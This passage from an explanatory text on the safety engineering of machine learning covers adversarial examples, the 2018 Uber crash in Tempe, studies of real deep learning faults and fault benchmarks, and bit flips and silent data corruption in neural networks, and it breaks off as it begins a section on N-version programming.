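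A hazardous error pattern is a dangerous sequence of errors. One example is a detector missing an obstacle for a certain total time as the car approaches it, whether in one stretch or several. To find these patterns, engineers start from a dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards through a model of the system. At each component, they look for the most general condition on its errors that would produce the behaviour. The result can serve as a requirement that limits how often the pattern may occur.

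Czarnecki and Kuwajima also point out that only perception has a ground truth. A pedestrian either was or was not in front of the camera, but a prediction of where she will walk has no single correct value when the software makes it. They count a prediction as an error if it rules out a plausible future, such as a turn by another car. In planning, actions are only better or worse. Faults are therefore harder to find further along the chain from camera to brakes, even in hand-written software.

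### Are adversarial examples a fault?

The bus that AlexNet classified as an ostrich is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) disputed the natural reading that the network contains a fault. They argued that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that correlate with the correct label. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can alter the faint ones without changing what a person sees.

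Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image until a network classified it as a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, almost all the training images now looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified about 63 percent of them correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The alterations must have carried information that also helps to classify real photographs.

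Nakkiran replied in the online journal Distill with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. A new network trained on images with these alterations did not learn to classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations carried no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such cases exist and saw no conflict with their claim that many adversarial examples come from real patterns. Both experiments seem sound, and they suggest that adversarial examples have more than one cause.

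The answer changes where developers should look. In Nakkiran's cases, the trained network has an oddity that another training run might not reproduce. In the cases that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the images and labels are correct and training met its objective, but there was no requirement that the model ignore patterns invisible to people. Developers can add one by training on altered images, which makes the network harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

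For a safety engineer, both kinds are faults. Avižienis and colleagues class an attack as an external fault, and the weakness that lets it succeed as an internal fault called a vulnerability. Burton lists robustness to small changes among the properties that a safety contract can guarantee. If the contract includes robustness, a model that classifies the altered bus as an ostrich violates it, however useful the pattern was.

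### The accident in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report reconstructs what the car's software did in the last seconds before the crash. The automated driving system reported no sensor or component failures during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
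|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

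The first label came from the radar and the rest from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The classifier was very probably a learned component, though NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes its behaviour but not how it was built. Its label kept changing and was never "pedestrian".

Each change of label was a failure of the classifier and an external fault for the path predictor. The predictor also had a fault of its own, because it was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. The sensors had tracked the woman walking across the road for three seconds when, 2.6 seconds before impact, the label changed to "bicycle". The predictor started again and predicted that the "bicycle", being in a traffic lane, would travel along that lane.

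The decisive error was the predicted path, as the timing shows. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a full stop from 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) takes about 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. To stop in time, it therefore had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The wrong labels before that point would have done no harm if the predictor had recovered by then, and the label had already been steady for half a second.

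An omission in the design made things worse. The system predicted that vehicles would follow their lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not at a crossing. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to this lack of provision for jaywalkers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the NTSB also says the system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Engineers could have found the omission beforehand, because the strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the fault had stayed dormant through a good deal of testing.

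When the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for another second. Uber had chosen this delay because it feared false alarms and sudden manoeuvres. Avižienis and colleagues classify such choices as deliberate but non-malicious development faults. These usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after the harm. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The last safeguard was the operator, who was looking down for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

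After the accident, Uber made the predictor keep an object's history when its label changes, added crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals it could predict for a pedestrian, and removed the delay in braking. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the newer software. According to Uber, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. But as the NTSB notes, that version also contained other changes, so the replay does not establish which correction would have saved her. To find out, Uber would have had to replay the data with one change at a time, starting with the old classifier and a predictor that kept each object's history.

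## What faults occur in real deep learning systems?

Most faults researchers have catalogued in deep learning systems are mistakes in the training data, the training settings or the code that builds the network. The catalogues come from interviews and from public records of problems that developers noticed and fixed. They include few cases of correctly trained models erring on rare inputs.

### A taxonomy of 92 fault types

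In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) studied programs that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three software frameworks for building neural networks. They read 477 discussions from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and 582 problem reports and code changes from GitHub, where developers share code. Only 149 of these 1,059 documents described a fault specific to deep learning, as opposed to an ordinary programming mistake such as a loop that stops at the wrong point.

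Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 mentions of faults. Humbatova and colleagues sorted the resulting 375 cases into 92 types under five main categories.

| Category | What can be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The structure of the network | A team used twice as many layers as it needed, and the smaller network worked better |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of the arrays of numbers (tensors) that pass through the network | A developer used an array with its rows and columns swapped |
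| Training | The data, their preparation, the training settings, the loss function or the testing | Annotators gave some images the wrong labels |
| GPU usage | The use of graphics processors, on which most networks train | The program refers to the wrong processor |
| API | The calls to the framework's own functions | The developer leaves out a necessary call |

Training is the largest category of faults. It includes faults in the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size η. One interviewee had seen accuracy change by as much as 10 to 15 percent when the team changed the step size by a factor of ten or a hundred.

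The frequency of faults differed greatly between the documents and the interviews. The most common fault in the documents was a wrong tensor shape, with 21 cases against 5 in the interviews. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, while the documents contained no cases of missing data and one of wrong labels. A program with mismatched shapes usually stops with an error message, which its developer can post on Stack Overflow, but users there can't supply missing training data. The interviews were the only source for 27 of the 92 fault types.

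Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers which faults they had encountered, using 15 broader groups because the full list was too long to show. Almost all of them, 95 percent, had encountered problems with training data. Hyperparameters and the preparation of training data followed at 86 percent each, and the type and general properties of the model at 81 percent. The fewest developers, 24 percent, had encountered missing, redundant or wrong layers. Of those who had encountered problems with training data, 61 percent called them critical and 78 percent said they took a lot of effort to find and fix.

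The survey is good evidence that these faults occur, but its 95 percent figure represents 20 of 21 respondents, and 13 of the respondents were personal contacts of the researchers. The survey also measures how many developers have ever encountered a given fault, which is weak evidence of how many finished models contain it.

None of the 92 types is a wrong weight in a finished network, which nobody could recognise by inspection.

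### Earlier counts of bugs

*An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) covers 175 bugs, 87 from Stack Overflow and 88 from 11 GitHub projects. The most common cause, with 44 bugs, was a new TensorFlow version that no longer worked with old code. Wrong model parameters or structure caused 38, and misuse of the framework's functions caused 33. In 112 cases the program reported an error or crashed, and in 40 it ran but gave poor accuracy or other unexpected results.

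Such a fault can stay dormant for a long time. In one of their examples, a tutorial program calculated its loss with y log p, where y is the correct answer (0 or 1) and p is the network's predicted probability that y is 1. If y is 0 and p shrinks to 0, the program has to multiply 0 by the logarithm of 0, which is undefined. The program worked on its original data set but crashed on another after about 8,000 training steps, and the error message pointed to a different line. Adding a tiny constant to p removed the fault.

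*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) examined a larger sample of 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub code changes for five frameworks, and found 970 bugs. Data bugs, in which the input was badly formatted or uncleaned, made up 26 percent of the bugs in the Stack Overflow posts. About two thirds of all the bugs crashed the program. Data preparation accounted for 32 percent of the bugs, training for 27 percent and choosing the model for 23 percent.

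These shares depend partly on who classifies the bugs. At first, the two researchers who labelled the bugs agreed barely more often than chance, and they needed a training session before their labels matched well.

The proportions of bug types and causes also depend on where the bugs come from. In Islam and colleagues' TensorFlow samples, data bugs made up 30 percent of the bugs from Stack Overflow and none of those from GitHub, and changes to the framework's functions caused 9 percent of the Stack Overflow bugs and 58 percent of the GitHub bugs. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gap for such changes, with 9 percent on Stack Overflow and 41 percent on GitHub. Islam and colleagues still concluded that nearly all bug types follow a similar pattern on both sites, because statistical tests found no significant difference. With only five frameworks to compare, such tests can easily miss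 large differences.

All three studies concern programs that use a framework, but a bug inside the framework itself can affect every model that developers build with it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,000 such bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J.

### How real are the faults in public benchmarks?

Researchers who write debugging tools test them on fault benchmarks, collections of faulty programs paired with corrected versions. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, first released in 2024, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) checked 490 entries from five benchmarks against the posts and code changes they supposedly came from. They set aside 185, for example because the link was dead or the entry contained no deep learning fault. They applied four conditions to the other 305.

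| Condition | Entries that met it, out of 305 |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the original | 161 |
| The correction matches the original | 222 |
| The training data match the original | 219 |
| The training data are realistic | 130 |
| All four | 47 (15.4%) |

Some of the mismatches are drastic. In one Stack Overflow post, a developer complained that a model gave zero whenever the right answer was negative. The fault was real, because the output layer used a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The benchmark's makers did not have the developer's data file, so they arranged the correct answers printed in the post into eight columns and trained the model on those, without any of the original inputs.

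Jahangirova and colleagues next tried to reproduce 90 faults, running each faulty and corrected program 20 times. For faults in tensor shapes, they dropped the two conditions on training data because a shape mismatch does not depend on realistic data. They reproduced 49 faults (54 percent), 46 of which behaved the same way in every run. Much of the success came from the benchmark of shape faults; they reproduced only 20 of the other 46 faults.

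Some attempts failed because the programs needed software versions that no longer install. In nine entries from one benchmark, the corrected network did not perform significantly better than the faulty one, and in two it performed worse. It may take many repeated runs to tell whether a change to a network's training corrected a fault.

Many entries also contain more than one fault. In 38 percent of the entries, the correction changed several things, and in one it changed 13. Nobody can tell from such an entry which change mattered. The same problem arose with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash.

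The benchmarks are narrow as well. About 84 percent of the entries come from Stack Overflow, and 52 of the 90 bugs with an identifiable, well-known data set use MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. A tool that finds faults in these programs may do much worse on a pedestrian detector.

### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

Usable real faults are scarce, so researchers also make artificial ones by changing one thing in a working program, such as the labels of some training images. The changed program is called a mutant. If a test set doesn't reveal a difference between the mutant and the original, it may also fail to reveal a real mistake.

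Some tools imitate faults by changing the data or the program and then training a new network. Others alter the weights or neurons of a trained network, which is much quicker but resembles damage to a computer's memory more than a developer's mistake. Humbatova and colleagues found that the methods available in 2019 had counterparts for only 6 of the 92 fault types in their taxonomy. A later tool, DeepCrime, can make 24 kinds of change based on studies of real faults. Jahangirova and colleagues judged that using it repeatedly could imitate 62 of the 305 entries in their benchmark. It cannot imitate shape mismatches, which account for almost half of the entries.

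Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured whether mutants fail on the same inputs as real faults. They used 86 faults, 19 in training data and 67 in programs. For each, they trained the corrected version, the faulty version and the mutants five times. A test input reveals a fault in a given run if the corrected network classifies it correctly and the faulty one does not. If m is the share of runs in which an input reveals the mutant, and f the share in which it reveals the real fault, then

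coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

similarity = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

with each sum taken over all test inputs. Suppose a mutant fails on 100 images in every run, the real fault on 260, and 60 of these images are the same. The coupling is 60/100 = 0.6, because most images that reveal the mutant also reveal the real fault. The similarity is only 60/300 = 0.2, because the two sets of failures barely overlap.

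These invented numbers are close to the results for the better mutants. Changes made before training had typical couplings of up to about 0.6, depending on the kind of change, and similarities of about 0.15 to 0.25. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, though Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for these changes. Their advantage over changes to trained networks was statistically significant on both measures. However, they took a lot of computing time, and some programs needed days to produce their mutants.

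A developer can therefore use such mutants to check whether a test set is sensitive to mistakes in training, but the mutants' failures overlap too little with those caused by real mistakes to predict which pedestrians the classifier would miss.

Some of the faults counted as real in this comparison were probably artificial too. The 67 program faults come from three of the benchmarks that Jahangirova and colleagues examined. One of these, DeepFD, supplied 25 faults, but only 2 of the 36 DeepFD entries they analysed met all four conditions for realism.

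### Language models and agents

An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls other software to carry it out and acts on the results. Its developers usually use a model that another company trained, so they cannot correct the labels or the loss function. The taxonomies of agent faults published in 2026 mostly cover the software around the model.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) attributes 52 percent of the bugs in agent frameworks to general programming faults. Another 21.5 percent are specific to agents: 11.7 percent involve connecting the model, 5.9 percent involve managing the context (the text the model receives at each step), and 3.9 percent involve coordinating the parts of the system. For example, a context fault might drop the user's safety instruction when the conversation grows too long, and a coordination fault might leave two agents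 waiting for each other's answers.

An earlier taxonomy of bugs in language model software had no categories for context or coordination. These categories are partly new labels, since the earlier taxonomy would have counted coordination problems as errors in the code's logic. The finer labels are still useful, because a model that never received a safety instruction may give a dangerous answer even though nothing is wrong with its training, and an investigator who looked only at the model would miss the cause.

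*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) draws on 13,602 problem reports and proposed code changes from 40 projects and analyzes 385 faults in detail. It also examines which faults, symptoms and causes tend to occur together, and finds that faults often spread from one component to another. The 145 practitioners surveyed considered its fault taxonomy representative but suggested refining its treatment of coordination between agents and of how well developers can observe what a system is doing.

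### What the lists leave out

These lists include only faults that bothered a developer enough to be reported, fixed or remembered. Developers notice crashes at once, which helps explain why crashes make up about two thirds of the bugs that Islam and colleagues counted. But a crash during training harms nobody. The dangerous faults are those that leave the program running. For example, an interviewee told Humbatova and colleagues about a network that trained without any error message on images whose colour channels were in the wrong position.

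The counts also show only the share of each cause among reported bugs. They do not include the number of models without such bugs or the hours that any of the models ran, so an engineer cannot derive a failure probability from them for a safety calculation.

The larger gap concerns model errors that no human mistake caused. Jahangirova and colleagues count a problem as a deep learning fault only if the model is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error in development or training. By this definition, there may be no fault when a car's classifier misses 2 percent of pedestrians even though its developers collected images that match the operational profile, labeled them correctly and chose sensible settings.

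The taxonomy's fault type "not enough training data" may apply to backlit pedestrians, if the developers could have known that they needed more such images. But if the label were applied to every remaining error, it would fit any imperfect model, and developers could no longer learn from it what they had done wrong.

Faults in the wider system are also missing from the five categories from 2019, which deal with building and training a network. For example, the path predictor in the Tempe crash discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, a decision that would not fit easily into any of the five.

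### Failure mode and effects analysis of training

The lists are most useful for improving the development process. Carmakers apply failure mode and effects analysis to manufacturing as well as to hardware parts, asking how each step on the production line could go wrong. *Introducing The ML FMEA* treats model training as such a production line. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, from the self-driving vehicle developer Torc Robotics and from TÜV Rheinland, presented the method in June 2025. They say existing standards call for this kind of analysis but give little guidance on how to do it.

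They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and provide a template with failure modes and countermeasures for each. If a request for data goes out late, for instance, the model may train on images from the wrong season, so the request should state the season and time of day. If a camera's and a lidar's clocks are out of sync, the combined data will show objects in the wrong places. Time stamps and cross-checks between the sensors can correct this.

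The team then rates how severe each failure mode is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The table applies this method to four faults of the kinds described above, with invented ratings from 1 to 10.

| Step | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
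|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | Nobody asks for images with a low sun | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |
| Validate data | Annotators have overlooked backlit pedestrians | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Preprocess data | Colour channels are in the wrong position, without an error message | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| Train model | Tensor shapes do not match and the program stops | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

If the developers start counting their images by the height of the sun, the first fault becomes easier to detect. Its detection rating drops to 3 and its priority number to 150, which makes the overlooked labels the most urgent problem.

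Fault taxonomies can supply rows for such a table that a team might not think of, but they are a poor source for the ratings. Ratings based on Stack Overflow questions would give shape mismatches the most attention, because people ask about them so often. The severity ratings in the survey by Humbatova and colleagues describe trouble for developers, not harm to people on the road. The priority numbers are only a ranking aid, so 400 does not mean twice the risk of 200.

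The analysis can account for errors that remain after faultless training only indirectly, through the steps in which developers analyse and validate the model. The failure mode in those steps is a test that does not reveal the errors. If a classifier misses 5 percent of backlit pedestrians and the test set contains 30 independent images of them, the classifier has a 21 percent chance of passing without a miss.

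## What do random hardware faults do to a neural network?

Most random hardware faults leave a neural network's answer unchanged, but a few ruin it, and a fault during training can leave a defect in every copy of the finished model. The faults described so far came from data, code and human decisions. A learned component can also fail because the computer it runs on physically breaks down or is disturbed, and such a failure is random in the sense of IEC 61508.

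### Flipped bits and silent corruption

A computer stores every weight and intermediate result as bits. A transient fault, also called a soft error, flips a bit without damaging the circuit, for example when a high-energy particle strikes it. A permanent fault is lasting damage, which can, for example, make a multiplier always get one bit of its result wrong. Some defects are intermittent and cause errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

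A transient fault can have a lasting effect. If it flips a bit in a stored weight, the network uses the wrong weight for every input until someone reloads the model. A fault that occurs during a calculation corrupts only one result.

Engineers worry most about silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without a crash or an error message. A backup can take over after a crash, but when the corruption is silent, the rest of the system uses the wrong result as if it were valid.

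*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) lists deliberate attacks as a cause of flipped bits, alongside radiation and worn hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the memory rows on either side of another row so often that bits flip in the row between them. The damage looks the same as damage from a particle strike, but engineers can't give these attacks a failure rate because an attacker chooses when they happen.

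### Why one bit matters more than another

Many networks store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. The value is

± m × 2^(E − 127)

where m comes from the mantissa bits and normally lies between 1 and 2, and E is the whole number in the exponent bits. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, use the example of 0.15625, which equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. Its stored exponent is therefore 124, or 01111100 in binary.

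| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.156250015 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.21875 |
| Exponent bit worth 64, from 1 to 0 | about 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 128, from 0 to 1 | about 5 × 10³⁷ |

The third flip reduces the weight to almost zero, which seldom matters in a network with millions of others. The fourth makes the weight so large that it outweighs everything else in its layer. This flip could happen to nearly any weight, because nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude and so have a 0 in the highest exponent bit.

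The number format determines how much a bit flip can change a weight. The 16-bit format float16 has only 5 exponent bits, so flipping the highest one turns 0.15625 into only 10,240. bfloat16, also a 16-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and is as vulnerable as the 32-bit format. If 8-bit integers represent weights between −1 and 1, a single flip can change a weight by at most about 1.

The effect also depends on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its weighted sum. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative sums with zero, so it removes an enormous negative value but passes on an enormous positive one. Hong and colleagues compared two small networks that differed only in this function. About 50 percent of the weights in the ReLU network contained a bit whose flip would cut accuracy by more than a tenth, compared with 99 percent in the network that used PReLU,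 which lets negative values through.

### Fault injection in image classifiers

Natural faults are too rare to wait for, so researchers use fault injection, which means deliberately flipping bits and comparing the output with that of a fault-free run. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated specialised chips running four image classifiers. They flipped one bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each latch (a small circuit that holds a value between steps of a calculation), and counted the runs in which the top label changed.

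With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 0.38 percent of the flips changed AlexNet's label. The share was 7.19 percent with a 32-bit fixed-point format that covers values up to about 2 million, and about 0.03 percent with one that covers values only up to 32.

Most bit flips disappeared before reaching the output. In AlexNet, ReLU and pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) removed about 84 percent of them before the last layer. Normalisation layers also helped by averaging faulty values with correct neighbours. Flips in the final layers were more harmful because those layers directly determine the ranking of the labels.

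Engineers can turn these results into a failure rate. One memory in the simulated chip holds 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits. Li and colleagues assume 20.5 flips per megabit in a billion hours, so this memory would have about 125 flips in that time. In ConvNet, a small network with five layers, 69.7 percent of flips in this memory changed the label, which gives 87 failures per billion hours. In AlexNet, only 0.16 percent did, which gives 0.2. ISO 26262 suggests a rate below 10 for the whole chip, regardless of the network's accuracy.

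Even ConvNet's rate is only about one failure every 11 million hours, whereas a classifier with a 5 percent error rate gives many wrong labels every hour on working hardware. The carmakers' limit on random hardware failures is therefore very strict compared with the errors the network makes anyway.

### Do neural networks tolerate hardware faults by nature?

People often claim that neural networks tolerate random hardware faults, because a network spreads its knowledge over so many weights that no single one matters much. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which an image classifier lost no more than 5 percent accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Developers also routinely delete many of a network's weights to make it faster, with little loss of accuracy.

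Hong and colleagues tested single-bit flips in 19 image classifiers, covering every bit of every weight in the smaller models and a sample in the larger ones. In all but the PReLU network, 40 to 51 percent of the weights contained at least one bit whose flip would cut accuracy by more than a tenth. In the five models where they recorded the flip's direction, every damaging flip in the sign and exponent bits went from 0 to 1.

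A random flip will usually miss these bits. In the classifier VGG16, 42 percent of the sampled weights were vulnerable. If each vulnerable weight has one dangerous bit out of 32, about 1.3 percent of random flips do serious damage. At a similar rate, 2,600 flips in 32-bit weights would include more than 30 damaging ones, so the tolerance found in the earlier study can't hold for every kind of error.

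Neural networks tolerate many small changes but can fail after one very large change. Whether a bit flip causes a large change depends on developers' choices. For example, when Hong and colleagues capped the output of AlexNet's units at 6, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47 to 3 percent.

### Language models in use

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected bit flips into three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters while the models answered questions from 13 test sets. Each trial flipped one bit in a float16 number, and each question had ten trials. They changed values inside the running program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a tool that comes closer to the physical event by flipping bits in a graphics processor's registers while the processor executes individual instructions.

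On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.5 percent when a bit flip affected the calculation of the answer's first token. On a programming test, it fell from 42.4 to 37.4 percent when the flip changed a weight during that calculation. Every trial contained a flip, so these figures measure the average damage per flip. The average loss in ordinary use, where flips are rare, would be far smaller.

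As in the image classifiers, flipping the highest exponent bit did the most harm. It reduced one model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0 to 62.8 percent, while flips in other bit positions never brought it below 80.5 percent. Huang and colleagues also found that models recovered best with integer weights, followed by float16, the 32-bit format and bfloat16.

In a language model, an error can also spread from one token to later ones, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In one mathematics problem, a bit flip was harmless at most steps but reduced accuracy by up to 10 percent at two of them. Huang and colleagues suspect that those two steps produce important tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault.

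In the same study, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each input, lost less accuracy from flipped weights than an ordinary model of the same family, because many flips landed in weights that were not in use. The router, which selects the weights to use, was very sensitive to flips, but it contains less than 0.1 percent of the model's weights.

### Silent corruption in large training runs

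Training a large language model occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, so rare faults have many chances to occur. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. If Meta used all of its roughly 16,000 processors throughout, it had one known event per about 3.5 million processor-hours. The true rate may be higher, because operators can count only the corruption they detect.

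Ma and colleagues studied real faulty hardware instead of simulated bit flips. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. Some of these were healthy until they had been used in training, which fits the definition of a random hardware failure. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy machine at the same time, with every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between the results came from corruption.

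Error rates varied widely between machines. One got nearly 3 percent of the values wrong in part of the calculation, while others made no mistakes for long periods. During initial training, the loss curves on all 15 machines were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights gradually drifted away from its weights. On one machine, the weights matched exactly until step 450 and then drifted about as fast as on most of the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then determines how fast the paths separate.

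A hardware fault can change the course of training without making the model worse. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing language model further on sets of questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been shuffled differently. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading test, and the finished model got every question wrong. On others, the loss jumped early enough for training to recover.

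*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated which faults leave lasting damage. The researchers injected bit flips into two small language models and compared the highest loss during training with the loss at the end. Faults in the queries and keys, which a model uses to calculate how strongly tokens influence one another, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest differences at the end. Most other faults in calculating the model's output caused bigger jumps that faded. An operator who watches only for jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the most harmful faults. The main experiment corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1 percent of the training steps, so it is better evidence of where training is sensitive than of how much damage natural faults do.

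### How a random fault becomes a systematic defect

If a fault changes a model's weights during training, replacing the faulty processor doesn't repair the weights. The developers freeze the model and install it in every product, so a random fault in the training computer leads to systematic failures on the road.

The same thing could happen to a written specification. The number 10 is 01010 in binary, and flipping the bit worth 16 turns it into 26. If this happened in a file that sets a shutdown limit of 10 bar, every unit built from the file would shut down at 26 bar.

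| Where the fault strikes | How long the effect lasts | Products affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculation in use | One answer, or the rest of a longer text | One | None needed afterwards |
| A stored weight in one product | Until someone reloads the model | One | Reload the weights |
| A circuit in one product, permanently | Until someone replaces the part | One | Replace the part |
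| A calculation during training | Possibly for the life of the model | All | Retrain from a point before the fault |

The failure rate of the customer's hardware doesn't cover the faults in the last row. An engineer could estimate how often faults occur in the training computers, but couldn't use that estimate alone to work out how often the finished model will fail.

It is unclear how serious training faults are in practice. Even a brief test would catch the model that got every answer wrong, and most of the others resembled normally trained models. The worrying case is a model with normal average accuracy but an unusual weakness, such as poor detection of backlit pedestrians. Ma and colleagues measured overall accuracy and disagreement, which might not reveal such a weakness. They also did not trace any defect in a deployed product to a training fault.

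### Protection against hardware faults

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. A common scheme adds 8 bits to every 64, corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. Error-correcting memory protects stored weights but not the arithmetic done with them. Huang and colleagues note that some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full protection.

Range checks flag values that are too large or too small. Li and colleagues recorded the range of values in each layer during fault-free runs and added a 10 percent margin. In AlexNet's seventh layer, values normally lie between −15.0 and 11.9, so the check rejects anything outside about −16.5 to 13.1. Across three networks, such checks detected 92.5 percent of the faults that changed the label. They work poorly with narrow number formats, in which faulty values look normal. They also can't be relied on to detect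 mistakes the network makes without a hardware fault, because a classifier can miss a backlit pedestrian while every value is in its usual range.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* that duplicating the whole calculation adds too much overhead. Checksums add less. Suppose a layer has weights 5 and 6 and receives the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 6), and applying the weights to this also gives 56. If a fault changes 39 to 43, the outputs add up to 60, which no longer matches the 56 calculated from the summed inputs.

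Huang and colleagues prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss from injected faults by using checksums to check about 31 percent of the matrix arithmetic. But Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably detect corruption on real faulty machines. They recommend repeating calculations on a separate machine and comparing the results.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes repeating the latest training step whenever a change to the weights looks suspicious. Xia and colleagues repeat only the query and key calculations, watch for abnormal values elsewhere, and protect the gradients (the slopes that training uses to adjust the weights) by rescaling them. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011. Flipping the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536.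 If the program first multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, the stored exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. That bit is now 1, so flipping it shrinks the gradient, which does much less harm. The program reverses the scaling before it updates the weights. The highest exponent bit is still 0 after scaling, so the worst flip remains possible.

In tests on two models with up to about a billion parameters, the three measures together kept the final loss almost equal to that of fault-free training and added 1.7 to 6.8 percent to the running time. When each fault corrupted only ten values, the rescaling alone provided most of the benefit. These tests used transient faults, and a permanently damaged circuit might produce the same wrong result both times.

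Comparing two calculations reveals a fault only if the fault affects them differently. If a stored weight is wrong, a checksum calculated with that weight will still match, and a second run on the same computer will give the same answer. Comparing the answer with one from a second computer that has its own copy of the weights would reveal the fault. But if the weight went wrong during training, both copies will contain the error, and both computers will give the same wrong answer.

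## Why do independently written programs fail on the same inputs?

Independently written programs fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the hard ones even if they have never met. This matters for redundancy because a second copy of a program repeats all its mistakes, and an obvious alternative is to have another team write the program from scratch.

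### N-version programming

In N-version programming, N teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. All N versions run on every input, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, trace the method to the late 1970s, when engineers borrowed the idea from redundant hardware.

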